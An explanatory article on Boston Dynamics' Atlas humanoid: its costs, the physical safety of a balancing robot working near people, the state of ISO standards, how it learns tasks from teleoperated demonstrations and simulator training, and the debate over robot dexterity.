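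Boston Dynamics says a technician can replace any limb at the customer's site in less than five minutes, and it plans to train and certify customers' own maintenance staff. The robot can return to work with a spare arm, and the damaged one can be repaired later on a bench. If an arm failed once in every 100 hours of work, a hypothetical rate, a four-hour wait for repair would take up 3.8% of the robot's time. A five-minute replacement would take up less than 0.1%, as long as a technician and a spare arm were ready. Boston Dynamics has not published how often customers should expect to replace a limb, and nobody outside the company has published a timed replacement.

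Almost everything in the design depends on the actuators from Hyundai Mobis. Robotics Press' *Boston Dynamics (Hyundai)* points out that Mobis is the only actuator supplier the company has named, so a problem there could stop production of the whole robot. A second supplier would reduce that risk but split the large orders that make the parts cheap.

### What Atlas costs

Boston Dynamics has not published a price for Atlas. The Korea Daily reports that the company said in the September documentary that it had cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80% between prototype and production. It didn't name the components, so the effect on the cost of the whole robot is unclear. If they made up a quarter of the cost of the parts, the total parts cost would fall by 15 to 20%. Robotics Press puts actuators at more than 60% of the cost of materials, and McMaster, the finance chief, put them at roughly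 70%. If the cuts applied to all the actuators, a share of 60 to 70% would mean a fall of 36 to 56% in the total.

Outside estimates of Atlas's price and production cost are hard to reconcile. Notebookcheck reports that the latest Atlas costs $300,000 to make and that cheaper actuators could reduce this to $130,000 by 2030. ThePricer cites analysts who put an early unit at $130,000 to $140,000 in January 2026, excluding software connections, repairs and site preparation. Nakamura also gives a purchase price of $130,000 and attributes it to a South Korean government research institute. The same figure therefore appears as both a current price and a possible production cost in 2030. If Notebookcheck's current figure is right, selling Atlas for $130,000 would mean losing $170,000 on each robot.

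The higher figure seems more plausible for the first robots. An Atlas at $130,000 would cost barely more than a basic Spot, a much smaller machine that the company has made for years. Reaching $130,000 by 2030 would also be hard, because it requires a 57% cut from $300,000. If actuators make up 60 to 70% of the cost, making them 80% cheaper would save 48 to 56%, which would not be enough on its own.

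Boston Dynamics expects most customers to earn back their investment within two years. To do that at a price of $130,000, a robot working one shift of 2,000 hours a year would have to save $32.50 per hour, not counting maintenance, electricity and software. With three shifts, it would have to save about $11 per hour. At $300,000, the figures would be $75 with one shift and $25 with three. Notebookcheck cites analysts who think even $130,000 is too much to replace a skilled worker. They may be right for a plant that runs a single shift, but $130,000 would be cheap for a robot that could work around the clock at a person's pace.

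## Safety when a balancing robot works near people

Factories usually make a robot arm safe by cutting its power. Brakes lock its joints, so it stays in place and a worker can approach it. Atlas, however, needs its motors to stand. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid leaves it unable to catch itself or sink down under control, as a safety vendor explains in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore says a humanoid "can fall over and crush you", as quoted in humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

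The product version of Atlas weighs 90 kilograms. If its center of mass is at half its height, 0.95 meters up, a fall could release up to 90 × 9.8 × 0.95 ≈ 840 joules. A 43-kilogram sack dropped from two meters hits the floor with the same energy. If Atlas toppled stiffly, like a felled tree, its head would land at about 7.5 meters per second, or 27 kilometers per hour. With limp joints, it would more likely fold at the knees and land close to its feet, endangering a smaller area.

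Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has kept his distance from walking humanoids since one fell when he was, in his words, "way too close". According to *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, he argues that a full-sized humanoid falls with eight times the energy of one half its size. Eight is the ratio of their masses, but the larger robot's center of mass also drops twice as far, so the energy ratio for a simple fall is closer to sixteen.

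A machine can cut power to its motors immediately, which is called a category 0 stop, or only after it has come to rest, which is a category 1 stop. Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid Digit, adopted the second method because Digit fell when it lost contact with a safety controller outside the robot. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a separate safety computer inside the robot, which steps in if the main software fails, and a category 1 stop that also works when communication breaks down. Pressing Digit's emergency stop now leaves the actuators powered until the robot can stop gently, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

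A controlled stop still needs power and working sensors. If a battery connection breaks or a leg actuator fails, the robot may fall anyway. Boston Dynamics did not explain in its product announcement how Atlas behaves in an emergency stop.

### Pausing instead of a fence

Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to work without a cage, so it relies on fenceless guarding, in which sensors detect people and vehicles. If someone comes within "a certain radius", the robot pauses until they pass. Boston Dynamics says the system draws on practice in the autonomous vehicle industry. The company also padded the robot and left few pinch points, the gaps between moving parts that can trap a finger. Vision Systems Design's *Inside Atlas* (2026) reports from a company webinar that the cameras in Atlas's head have a wide, mostly unobstructed view and can tilt toward the ground. A large part in the robot's hands could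 presumably still block its view of some of the floor ahead.

Boston Dynamics has not published the radius, the time Atlas takes to stop or how often the sensors miss a person, and it has announced no safety certificate from an outside body. Even a low miss rate matters. If 30 people an hour walked past one robot that worked 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, there would be 144,000 approaches a year, and sensors that missed one in 10,000 would miss about 14. Most of those misses would end harmlessly, but a plant with hundreds of robots would have thousands of misses a year.

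The pause protects people from a moving arm or from a robot walking into them, but not from a fall. A paused Atlas is still balancing, so a fault could make it topple onto the person it stopped for, and padding would not help much.

### How much distance a pause needs

The smallest safe radius depends on how fast the person and the robot approach each other and how long the robot takes to react and stop. In simplified form:

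distance = closing speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + reach

The speeds and times below are illustrative and do not come from Boston Dynamics. A person walks at 1.6 meters per second. If Atlas is standing at a rack, it needs half a second to detect the person and stop its arms. If it is walking toward the person at one meter per second, it needs one second, because it has to finish a step before it can stand still.

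The answer depends heavily on which reach is used. An upright Atlas might reach one meter in front of its body. If it fell stiffly with an arm above its head, its hand could land 2.3 meters from its feet, the same distance it can reach upward while standing.

| Illustrative case | Closing speed | Reaction and stopping time | Distance to avoid the arm | Distance to avoid a full-length fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
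| Atlas stands at a rack | 1.6 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.8 m | 3.1 m |
| Atlas walks toward the person | 2.6 m/s | 1.0 s | 3.6 m | 4.9 m |

The formula slightly overstates the distance because the robot slows down while stopping. A real calculation would also add a margin for sensor measurement errors.

A circle with a radius of 1.8 meters covers about 10 square meters of floor, and one with a radius of 4.9 meters covers about 75. In a crowded plant, the larger circle would include neighboring workstations and probably the aisle, so Atlas would pause for people who weren't working with it. Someone passing close by at walking speed spends about two seconds inside the smaller circle and six inside the larger. With 30 passers-by an hour, Atlas would stand still for about one minute of each hour with the smaller circle and three with the larger, plus the time it needs to resume its task. It would stay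 stopped for as long as anyone worked inside the circle.

A common compromise is to make a robot slow down when someone enters an outer zone and stop only when they enter an inner one. A slower robot needs less distance to stop, so the inner zone can be smaller. Boston Dynamics has described Atlas pausing, but not slowing down first.

Agility also moved away from cages in September 2026, when it unveiled Digit 5. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. The new one stops or sits down when people come near, and it gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting lowers the robot's center of mass, so a fall would release less energy. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls.

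Agility is also adding safety measures outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with the safety company FORT Robotics on a hand-held stop control and on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A sensor on a wall can detect someone behind a rack before the robot can, which gives the robot more time to react. Boston Dynamics advertises Atlas as needing no bolted-down infrastructure, so the company has a commercial reason to keep the sensing on board.

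### The fall on *60 Minutes*

The Atlas prototype fell while attempting a duck walk, a walk in a deep squat, as *60 Minutes* was filming at Boston Dynamics, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). "We love when things like this happen, actually," Kuindersma said, explaining that a fall often teaches the engineers something new about the system.

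That is a reasonable attitude in a laboratory. Engineers can check the sensor readings to see whether a foot slipped or an actuator ran out of force, then repeat the situation in simulation. A duck walk is also a deliberately awkward movement that no factory job requires, so this fall is weak evidence of how often Atlas would fall while carrying parts across a level floor. But robots can fall during easy work too. IEEE Spectrum recalled that a Digit collapsed while stacking boxes at a trade show in 2023, and that the video spread widely.

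A fleet of robots can have falls every day even if each robot rarely falls. If each robot fell once in 1,000 working hours, a hypothetical rate, 100 robots working 16 hours a day would fall 1.6 times a day. When a robot has worked *N* hours without falling, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*N* falls per hour. To show a rate below one fall in 10,000 hours, Boston Dynamics would therefore need 30,000 hours without a fall, or about six robots working two shifts for a year. Any major software change would weaken this evidence, because the robots would no longer balance exactly as they did in testing.

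### The rules in late 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes voluntary safety standards that manufacturers use to show customers and regulators that a machine is safe. No published ISO standard yet covers a humanoid that walks around a factory.

ISO published a revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, early in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024) shows that the revision had reached the publication stage in December 2024. The revised standard covers robots and their installation in a workplace but not the risks of a robot that moves around. According to BSI, the British standards body, two other standards do not fill this gap, because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance and ISO 13482, for service robots, excludes industry.

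ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. The draft applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Atlas fits that definition. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the text had reached consultation on a committee draft by June 2026. It still needs a public enquiry and final approval. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a review of five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots, none of which ISO had published. ISO had announced no publication date for 25785-1.

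Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 would not cover some of Atlas's intended uses. The draft leaves out the hazards of freezer work, although Boston Dynamics says Atlas can operate at -20°C. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, which may well describe the prototype on the CES stage. ISO has left the safe integration of balancing robots into a workplace to a later Part 2. Part 2 may matter more to Hyundai, because the danger depends heavily on where the racks stand, who walks past and what the robot is carrying.

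Boston Dynamics is waiting for these rules and also helping to write them. Its employee Federico Vicentini is among those leading the American work on ISO 25785-1, according to Tech Briefs (2025). Manufacturers normally take part in standards work because they know the machines best.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, set up a study group in 2024 to find gaps in existing standards. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), identifies stability as the critical bottleneck. Existing rules for collaborative robots limit the force of contact, but a humanoid can also fall on someone it had not touched while working. Atlas is more than a third heavier than the average humanoid in the group's survey, which weighed 66 kilograms. According to Rocking Robots, the group called for new stability tests and for measures that track a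 robot's balance as it works, such as the position of its center of mass. The report is a roadmap for organizations that write standards, so manufacturers cannot certify robots against it.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and covers humanoids whether or not the ISO standards are ready. Le Fil Robotique points out that the rules for a robot depend on its use, so the same humanoid could fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job. In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, some of them on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The Georgia plant is outside both jurisdictions. Hyundai can use Atlas there before ISO finishes its standards, but it would have to justify the robot's safety with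 its own risk assessment.

### Factories before homes

Playter, then chief executive, told Crowe at CES that putting humanoids in homes first was the wrong strategy, citing high costs, low capabilities and a lack of safety standards. He said "We do want to go into homes", but not now, and that he looked forward to a robot lifting him out of bed in 20 years.

His point about standards was slightly too strong. ISO 13482 has covered personal care robots since 2014, and a new edition was in its final approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. But it is harder to make a robot safe in a home than in a factory, where managers can train workers, mark the floor and keep children out. In Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit says homes are difficult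 because of children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting failures and learning from them. iMerit has a commercial interest in that view because it sells data services to such companies, but the comparison is relevant to Boston Dynamics' claim that it borrowed its safety methods from autonomous vehicles.

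Companies selling home robots respond that the robot itself should be designed differently. 1X gave its humanoid NEO a soft body and kept its weight to about 30 kilograms. It began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000. Prather and Keller name 1X as one of only two exceptions among companies whose robots have hard shells of metal, carbon fiber or plastic. NEO is about 1.68 meters tall, and its fall would release at most about 250 joules of energy, less than a third of the figure for Atlas. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, also argues that a robot learns more in homes because it meets far more variety there than on a production line.

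The argument about weight is partly right, but 250 joules could still badly injure a toddler, and softness does not prevent a fall on the stairs. The argument about learning raises a concern because some of the lessons will come from mistakes made in customers' homes. Boston Dynamics could not copy the light design because Atlas has to lift 50 kilograms, and a 30-kilogram robot holding that load at arm's length would tip over.

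## How Atlas learns tasks and movements

Boston Dynamics trains Atlas in two ways. For work with the hands, such as putting a part on a shelf, an operator wearing a headset first does the job through the robot, and engineers train a policy to reproduce the recordings. For movements of the whole body, such as a cartwheel, thousands of virtual robots practice by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. An operator can't steer a robot through a cartwheel, but a simulator can calculate one fairly well because it involves rigid limbs and a flat floor. Simulators do much worse with a limp rope or a crumpled cloth, which a person handles without thinking.

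### Demonstrations through a headset

In August 2025 Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (TRI) published a report on learning from demonstrations. Their teams repeat a cycle of four steps. Operators guide Atlas through a task, both on the real robot and in simulation. Staff then review the recordings, filter out poor ones and label the rest. Engineers train one neural network on the data from all the tasks. Finally, they test it on a fixed set of tasks and use the results to decide what to record next.

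The operator wears a virtual reality headset that shows a three-dimensional view from the cameras in Atlas's head, and holds a controller in each hand. The controllers give some feedback when the robot touches something. If the operator moves a hand one centimeter, the robot's hand moves one centimeter. In the first version, the only extra tracker was on the operator's chest. Atlas could crouch to the floor or stretch to a high shelf, but the operator couldn't make it take a step. The team then put a tracker on each foot so that the robot could copy the operator's stance and steps. The foot trackers help even when Atlas stays in one place. To reach into a tote on the floor, for example, it needs a wide stance and bent knees, or its legs get in the way.

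A model predictive controller keeps the robot upright, so the operator does not have to. This software uses the equations of the robot's motion to predict the next moments, chooses forces that will follow the operator's commands without a fall, and then repeats the calculation with new sensor readings. Boston Dynamics used the same kind of controller for the parkour and dance videos. The trained network later replaces the operator and sends its commands through this controller too, as target positions for the hands, feet, torso, neck and fingers.

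A policy trained this way is limited by what the operator can do through the equipment. Kuindersma told CBS News that precisely controlling the grippers' force, not just their position, is still a challenge in teleoperation. If an operator can't feel how hard the robot is squeezing a plastic clip, the recordings will contain many grips with poorly controlled force.

### The large behavior model

The network is a large behavior model, a single policy that engineers train on demonstrations of many tasks. It has 450 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with today's language models. It takes in camera images, readings of the robot's joints and body position, and a written instruction. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and it produces movements by diffusion, which means it starts with random numbers and refines them into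 a sequence of movements.

The network starts with random numbers so that it doesn't simply average the operators' movements. Suppose some operators reached around a box on the left and others on the right. A network that learned the average would drive the hand into the box. A network that starts with random numbers can produce either of the two good movements, depending on the numbers.

Boston Dynamics trained the policy with a method called flow matching. It named the method without printing the equation, but the simplest common form is:

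*L*(*θ*) = E ‖*v*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*A*<sub>*τ*</sub>, *τ*, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖², with *A*<sub>*τ*</sub> = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | a recorded sequence of actions, written as a list of numbers |
| *ε* | a list of random numbers of the same length (the noise) |
| *τ* | a random number between 0 and 1 |
| *A*<sub>*τ*</sub> | a blend of the two lists: pure noise at *τ* = 0, the recorded actions at *τ* = 1 |
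| *o* | the observations: images, joint readings and the written instruction |
| *v*<sub>*θ*</sub> | the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to the actions |
| *θ* | the network's parameters |
| ‖ ‖² | the sum of the squared differences |
| E | the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of *τ* |
| *L* | the loss, which training makes as small as possible |

In an example with a single number, the recorded hand movement is 20 centimeters forward and the random number is −10. The correct direction is 20 − (−10) = 30. Halfway along, at *τ* = 0.5, the blend is 5. If the network outputs 26, the loss is (26 − 30)² = 16, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. When Atlas is working, it has no recording to compare with. The software draws a random number and repeatedly moves it a small way in the direction the network outputs, until *τ* reaches 1. If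 the number starts at −10 and the network outputs 30 at every step, it ends at 20.

Each prediction contains 48 actions, which cover 1.6 seconds at 30 actions per second. Atlas usually carries out only the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network makes a new prediction from more recent images. The second half of each prediction is mostly a guess, because conditions will have changed by the time Atlas would carry it out.

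If a part slips just after a prediction, the policy may therefore take up to 0.8 seconds to respond, plus the computing time. That delay is usually acceptable for picking up a part but not for balance. In the pendulum example from the stage walk, an offset of one centimeter grows to about six centimeters in 0.8 seconds, so the lower-level controller has to correct it long before the next prediction.

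The network also predicts when each action should happen, so engineers can speed up the robot without retraining the network. At double speed, Atlas carries out the 24 actions in 0.4 seconds. Boston Dynamics found that policies could usually run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the demonstrations without much loss of performance, although the physics of some tasks prevents this. A job that takes an operator 60 seconds in the headset would take the robot 30 to 40 seconds. But a factory would compare that with a person doing the job by hand, which is usually much faster than doing it through the headset.

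### The Spot Workshop

The main demonstration in the joint report used parts of Spot robots. Atlas took Spot legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. It then pulled out a bin on the bottom shelf and filled it with face plates. Once the cart was empty, it turned to a blue bin behind it and moved the remaining parts by the handful to a large wheeled container. A single policy controlled Atlas's movements throughout the uncut video, but a written prompt started each of the three jobs.

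Early versions of the policy could not recover when a part fell on the floor or the bin lid closed. The team recorded examples of the robot recovering from these accidents and retrained the network, which then handled them without anyone writing new code. This is an advantage over traditional programming, where an engineer has to foresee each case and specify what the robot should do. But someone still has to notice each kind of failure and demonstrate how to recover from it, and many more kinds of failure can happen in a car plant than in a demonstration room.

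The researchers also trained a policy on a test stand that consists only of Atlas's upper body. The stand tied a rope, flipped a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handled a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tire. Recordings from the stand can help train the full robot because the two share the same upper-body hardware, and operators can collect them without worrying about falls.

Boston Dynamics and TRI gave no success rates for any of these tasks, and the uncut video shows only one attempt.

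### Measured results from Toyota

TRI had measured success rates a month earlier, on a different robot. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) used two robot arms at a table, each with a simple gripper. They trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, 545 of them TRI's own and the rest from outside collections. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people judging the real-robot trials did not know which policy was running.

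The researchers compared a policy trained from scratch on one task with a large behavior model first trained on hundreds of tasks and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on that same task. The fine-tuned model matched the single-task policy with a third to a fifth of the demonstrations for that task. At setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them, and the single-task policy never finished the job.

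Broad training helped most when conditions changed. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on three of 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the broad training. When the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, it was clearly better on ten. This matters in a factory, where the light changes over the day and cameras eventually get bumped.

Without fine-tuning, the large model was clearly worse than the single-task policies in three of eight comparisons on real robots, and clearly better in none. The researchers blamed this partly on the model's limited ability to follow written instructions, and they also found a data-processing error after the tests. This matters for Atlas because Boston Dynamics built Atlas's policy on TRI's work and uses written prompts to switch it between jobs.

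Some of the failures were also strange. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model left the robot in its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. Even with fine-tuning, success rates were low on long jobs such as coring and slicing an apple. The researchers had made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time so that differences between policies would show. The rates therefore don't predict how well Atlas would handle car parts.

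Barreiros and colleagues also warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. They ran 50 trials per task for each policy and condition. If a robot succeeds in 25 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 64%. Many humanoid demonstrations rest on far fewer trials.

### Thousands of virtual robots

For the *60 Minutes* program, correspondent Bill Whitaker put on a motion-capture suit, which records how the wearer's body moves. According to The Robot Report, he did jumping jacks, walked and gestured. Atlas has different proportions and joints from a person, so software first had to convert these movements into ones the robot could make. Xsens, which supplies the motion-capture equipment, says this step keeps the joints within their limits and the robot balanced.

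More than 4,000 virtual copies of Atlas then practiced the movements for six hours, according to The American Bazaar. If the simulation ran in real time, that was more than 24,000 hours of practice, or about 2.7 years for one robot working nonstop. Engineers also added slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints to the simulation so that the policy would not depend on perfect conditions.

A technical report from 2026 explains this kind of training in detail. Boston Dynamics (2025) had agreed in February of that year to develop reinforcement learning for Atlas with the Robotics & AI Institute, a research organization that Marc Raibert set up. Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, describe the method that came out of the work. They start with a reference movement, which can come from motion capture, an ordinary video or an animation. At each moment, the policy receives the next pose in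 the reference, the current joint readings, the tilt and rotation of the torso, and its own last command. It outputs a small correction for every joint:

command to the joint = reference position + correction

The simulator then scores the result. The policy earns points for staying close to the reference and for not failing, and loses points for jerky commands or for pushing a joint past its limits. The score for closeness is a sum of terms like this one:

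*c* · exp(−*κe*²/*σ*²)

Here *e* is the error, for example in joint positions, *σ* is the tolerance for that error, *κ* sets how steeply the score falls, and *c* is the weight of the term. With *κ* = 1, a perfect match receives the full *c*, and an error as large as the tolerance receives 37% of it. The training algorithm tries random variations in the corrections and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

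A virtual robot that is just starting to learn a cartwheel falls almost at once and learns little from the attempt. The researchers therefore started more of the practice attempts in the parts of a movement where the robot failed most often. They also supported its body with a simulated force, as a gymnastics coach would by hand, and reduced that force to zero as the robot improved.

The real Atlas used the trained policies to walk, jog, roll, crawl, turn a cartwheel and perform a short breakdance. The researchers transferred the policies from the simulator without further training. Each policy had taken about ten hours to train on a single graphics processor. The average error in the joint angles was small, from 2.3 degrees for jogging to 5.9 degrees for an army crawl.

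Sleiman and colleagues also compared a learned policy with Boston Dynamics' model predictive controller in simulation:

| Movement | Average joint error, model predictive controller | Average joint error, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Roll on all fours | failed | 4.9° |
| Turn during a handstand | failed | 8.4° |
| Dance | failed | 5.5° |

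The controller was slightly better at walking, where engineers can easily specify when each foot touches the ground. It needs this timing in advance and can only handle contact through the hands and feet. A roll also involves knees and forearms, and noisy video does not show clearly when a dancer's foot lands. The learned policy works out its contacts through practice. This is a strong argument for reinforcement learning in factories too, where a worker might lean on a rack or brace a box with a knee.

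However, each policy performs only one movement on the real robot. The researchers did not test whether a policy trained on many movements could perform one it had not practiced, and they assumed a flat floor that isn't slippery. The robot also used no cameras. The limits were clearest in tests with the G1, a smaller humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The G1 climbed onto a 75-centimeter box in all five attempts. It also succeeded whenever it started within ten centimeters of its usual distance from the box and at roughly the usual angle, the range it had practiced, but it sometimes failed outside that range.

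### The refrigerator lift

In a video from May 2026, the product version of Atlas turns its torso around, squats, picks up a mini-fridge and carries it to an engineer. The policy that controls the robot learned this by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explain in *Training a humanoid robot for hard work* that they started with a simple animation instead of a human demonstration because they wanted to use joint movements that people can't make. The virtual robot earned points for staying close to the animation and for holding the fridge steady in its grippers. The simulator pushed and pulled the robot and the fridge, and varied the weight of the fridge, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors.

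Atlas practiced for millions of simulated hours. Running in real time, 4,000 virtual robots would need more than ten days to complete even one million hours, so the engineers must have used more robots or a faster simulation.

Cameras are not much help with the hardest part of the lift, because a full fridge looks the same as an empty one. But a full fridge pulls the arms down further, and the joints lag behind their commands. The policy uses these small errors to adapt to the weight and to the way the fridge settles against the robot's body. The engineers loaded the fridge with objects that could shift during the lift, which was a good test of this adaptation.

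TechRadar's *'We have not seen the limits of what Atlas can do'* reports that the fridge in the video weighed 50 pounds, the low end of the 50-to-70-pound training range, and that Atlas lifted more than 100 pounds in laboratory tests. The heavier lift is more impressive because policies often fail outside their training conditions, but Boston Dynamics did not publish the number of attempts.

The product robot's design helped because its body uses only two types of actuator, both of which turn a joint directly and are easy to simulate accurately. Rodriguez and colleagues can train a policy one day and test it on the robot the next. They report that movements that look good in simulation generally look good on the robot.

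The lift resembles the awkward two-person lifts that factories would like to automate, but the policy is trained for only one movement. To clear a loading dock, Atlas would also have to find each object, choose how to hold it and decide where to put it, which is closer to what the large behavior model does. In 2025, Boston Dynamics and TRI listed improving such models with reinforcement learning as one of their next steps.

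### A day per task, and one skill for every robot

Rodriguez and colleagues want to be able to train and deploy a new behavior "in as little as a day", though they acknowledge that the fridge took longer. Boston Dynamics can already train and deploy some movements that quickly. Sleiman and colleagues film a person with a phone in the morning, train the policy during the day and run it on the robot in the evening. Atlas learned a soccer kick and three dance routines from phone videos.

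A handling task takes more work because someone has to demonstrate it many times. TRI's operators recorded 46,063 demonstrations on real robots in 468 hours, or about 37 seconds each. At that rate, 200 demonstrations of a short task would take roughly two hours to record, or perhaps four if the operator spent as long putting everything back each time. Engineers could then train the network overnight. Fewer demonstrations may be enough as the models improve. Toyota expects this, and TRI's fine-tuning tests support it.

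A day is therefore realistic for a first version of a simple task, but not for a version that a factory can rely on. Engineers spent several days training Atlas to sort roof moldings at CES, and even then they stood by to take over. By the rule used earlier for falls, Boston Dynamics would need to test a policy about 3,000 times without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At one attempt per minute, that takes 50 hours, and the count starts again after every failure that leads to retraining.

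The other common claim is that once one Atlas learns a skill, every Atlas has it. eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* reports that Boston Dynamics uploads a working skill to every robot. Copying the policy is easy, since a network with 450 million parameters fits into a 0.9-gigabyte file at two bytes per parameter.

But a copied policy may not work equally well everywhere. Barreiros and colleagues tested some policies at robot stations that had not contributed demonstrations of the task, and others with unfamiliar objects or altered scenes. Success rates fell on most tasks in these tests. Atlas robots from one production line should be more alike than TRI's stations, which had different camera positions. But two plants will still have different racks, containers and lighting, so the robots may need some new demonstrations. And if a policy misjudges one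 kind of shiny part, every robot that uses it will probably make the same mistake.

Skills also don't transfer automatically to a new version of the robot. The August 2025 policy outputs a position for each of the gripper's seven joints, but the hand from October 2026 has 13. For any task that depends on the fingers, Boston Dynamics will have to convert its old recordings or collect new ones.

### The dispute over dexterity

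Rodney Brooks, the iRobot founder who keeps his distance from walking humanoids, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that current training methods will not give humanoids skillful hands, however much money companies spend on them. He has a commercial interest in the question because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. But he also has decades of experience building humanoids and robot hands, and his argument is specific enough to check against what Boston Dynamics has done.

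According to Brooks, machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways to record and prepare the signal. Speech software, for example, cuts the sound into short frames and separates the frequencies before any learning starts. Engineers could borrow these techniques from the telephone industry, which had found out what a listener needs to hear. Supporters of humanoids hope to repeat these successes by feeding a network enough data about hands, but nobody has developed comparable techniques for recording and replaying touch.

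People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands, and a video of their hands doesn't record what they feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

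Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. A policy maps the current sensor readings directly to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Brooks mainly criticizes Tesla and the American humanoid company Figure, which had announced that they would train their robots on videos of people. His criticism applies less to Boston Dynamics, whose operators work through the robot itself, with some touch feedback, and record the robot's own movements. Still, the large behavior model of August 2025 received only images, body readings and instructions, with no data from the fingertips. The company listed using touch to control grip force as future research. In January 2026, Kuindersma told CBS News that sensors on the fingers now supplied data to the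 network so that it could learn how much pressure to apply, which is closer to the approach Brooks recommends.

The test stand handled the rope and the tablecloth without any touch readings, which is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. TRI's arms also completed at least part of the apple-slicing task in every trial with the fine-tuned model. But Brooks had anticipated examples like the tablecloth. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold a towel with simple pinches accurate to one to three centimeters, and can see whether its grip is good. Such tasks look difficult but require little control of force.

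Even the match experiment supports Brooks less clearly than it seems to, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. A robot with poor touch might also manage many jobs slowly, but a factory could hardly use one that took four times as long as a person.

The point about planning is partly out of date, because Atlas's policy does more than react to the present moment. It uses a short history of observations and predicts 1.6 seconds of movement. That is enough time to close a hand around a part, but not to plan a job. In the Spot Workshop, the written prompts provided the plan. Boston Dynamics hopes that Google DeepMind's models will make Atlas better at planning.

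The refrigerator lift is the best counterexample to Brooks's point about missing data. Engineers who train a policy in a simulator do not need recordings of human touch, because the simulator calculates the contact forces and the policy learns from them through the robot's joints. The two sides agree on the role of the body. Brooks writes that human dexterity often involves the elbows, legs and front of the body, and Rodriguez and colleagues criticize other robot makers for relying too much on cameras and fingertips.

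It is much less certain that this approach can also work for the fingers. A fridge is large and rigid, so a one-centimeter error in the simulation may not matter. When a worker pushes an electrical connector into its socket, soft skin deforms around the plug, the cable pulls to one side, and a faint click shows that the plug is in. Engineers would have to simulate all of this accurately, and the robot would need sensors good enough to detect it.

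Sorting roof moldings requires a secure hold but not a delicate one, so it is a weak test of Brooks's argument. A job handling connectors, clips and rubber seals would test it properly. Boston Dynamics could train two policies on such a job, one with fingertip readings and one without, and compare their success rates over a few hundred attempts each.

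## What Google DeepMind and Nvidia supply

At CES, Boston Dynamics also announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of its former owner, Google. The companies aim to integrate DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into the product version of Atlas. Their joint research was due to begin at both companies within months and focus first on car factories (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Boston Dynamics had already committed all of its 2026 Atlas robots, with fleets due to ship to DeepMind and to Hyundai's training center in Georgia. TechSpot reports that the partnership also covers Spot, and that Atlas robots running Gemini would soon try manufacturing tasks in Hyundai's factories.

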